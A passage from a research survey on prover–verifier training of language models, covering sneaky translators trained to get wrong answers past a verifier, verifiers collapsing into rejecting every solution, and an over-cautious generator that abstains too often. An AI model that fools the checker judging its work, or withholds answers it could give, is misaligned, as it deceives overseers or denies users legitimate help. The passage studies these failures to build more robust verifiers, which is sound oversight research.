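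The schedule resembles that of Kirchner and colleagues. The translator and verifier both restart in each of eight rounds, and the translator trains against a fixed verifier until the sneaky translator catches up with the faithful one. In the verifier's training data, each round's translators have twice the weight of the previous round's, so the newest translators supply about half the data in later rounds. The translator's learning rate is 2.5 times the verifier's, but that is not a timescale ratio, because the two never train at the same time.

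The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing attacks in the second round than in the first, which suggests a more robust verifier. Kim and Lee did not run a human study. They judged legibility from samples, which became shorter and more structured, but one sample shows that this is not enough to make a solution easy to follow. The problem has 42 books borrowed yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42, calculates 126, and answers 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to see that 168 is right.

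### Verifiers that reject everything

Several later systems train a model together with its judge but do not reward any player for fooling the judge. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between a set number of updates for a generator, which solves mathematics problems, and a set number for a verifier, which checks each step. The generator's reward combines the correctness of its final answer with the verifier's assessment of the steps. This gave an average relative improvement of 25.5% on five mathematics benchmarks over training on final answers alone. The comparison removes the verifier's feedback, so it doesn't show which of the two should learn faster. *RL Tango* argues that they should improve at a similar pace, because a player that lags far behind holds back the other.

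Without a correction, the verifier in this system soon rejected every solution. If 90% of early solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects every solution is right 90% of the time, and the generator learns nothing from it. The remedy was to weight each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions with the same label, correct or incorrect. With nine incorrect solutions for every correct one, each correct solution counts three times as much as an incorrect one.

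*CoVerRL* (2026) reports the same collapse in a rival method that uses majority votes instead of an answer key. That method's final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. *CoVerRL* avoided the collapse by training its verifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and by using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so either change may have helped.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026) describe a milder version in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. They train a searcher to collect evidence and a generator to answer from it or abstain. The generator can become too cautious, so they add irrelevant documents to some sufficient evidence and reward the generator for answering anyway. Their system averaged 42.3% over seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. With another base model, the scores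 were 47.2% and 45.6%. One shared model plays both roles and minimises the sum of their losses so, as with the single model of Pásztor and colleagues, there is no slow player for a fast one to track.

A judge that rejects everything ignores the evidence, as the verifier does in the bad Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous prover–verifier game. The remedies here change the training data, the weights or the algorithm, but leave the order of play unchanged. None of these systems trains an adversary to get wrong answers accepted, so their results are not evidence of soundness.

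### How the schedules compare with the theory

| Training | Schedule | Faster learner | What the verifier follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In theory, for a leading verifier | many prover updates for each small verifier update | prover | total derivative |
| Erasure channel | five verifier updates per prover update | verifier | ordinary gradient |
| FindThePlus | one each, then up to 15 prover updates | neither, then prover | ordinary gradient |
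| Helpful and sneaky provers | separate phases, both restart each round | prover, within a round | ordinary gradient on past solutions |
| Graphs | equal learning rates | neither | ordinary gradient |
| Code | both restart each round | neither | imitation of its own successes |
| Translator | separate phases, both restart each round | translator, within a round | ordinary gradient on past solutions |

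*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats any slow outer optimiser as a leader and the fast inner optimiser paired with it as a follower. By that standard, the verifier is the leader in the experiments with separate phases, even though its updates do not account for the prover's response.

The good results therefore can't be attributed to the verifier leading during training. On the two small tasks, the final verifiers passed a test of the verifier-first condition, at least against the attacks that Anil and colleagues tried. But a complete and sound protocol is also a Nash equilibrium, and a verifier can reach it without having led. The comparison with collaborative training shows that a verifier needs to train against a prover that argues for false claims. It doesn't show whether leading helps, because it changes the prover's objective but not the order of play.

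These experiments don't test the warning against letting the prover lead either. None of the provers were trained to account for how the verifier would adapt, so they didn't have the incentive that makes a leading prover stop giving the verifier information.

A direct test would train the same networks from the same starting points with each combination of gradient and update ratio, then attack every frozen verifier with the same budget. This should be practical on the erasure channel, since Anil and colleagues ran their erasure-channel experiment on a laptop. Their prover has only about 12,000 parameters, few enough to estimate its response with Hessian-vector products. The results would mostly show how often each method gets stuck, because the two gradients agree once the verifier's loss is zero. A task for which the verifier has no perfect rule would reveal more, because the verifier's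 loss would stay above zero and the two gradients could lead to different rules.
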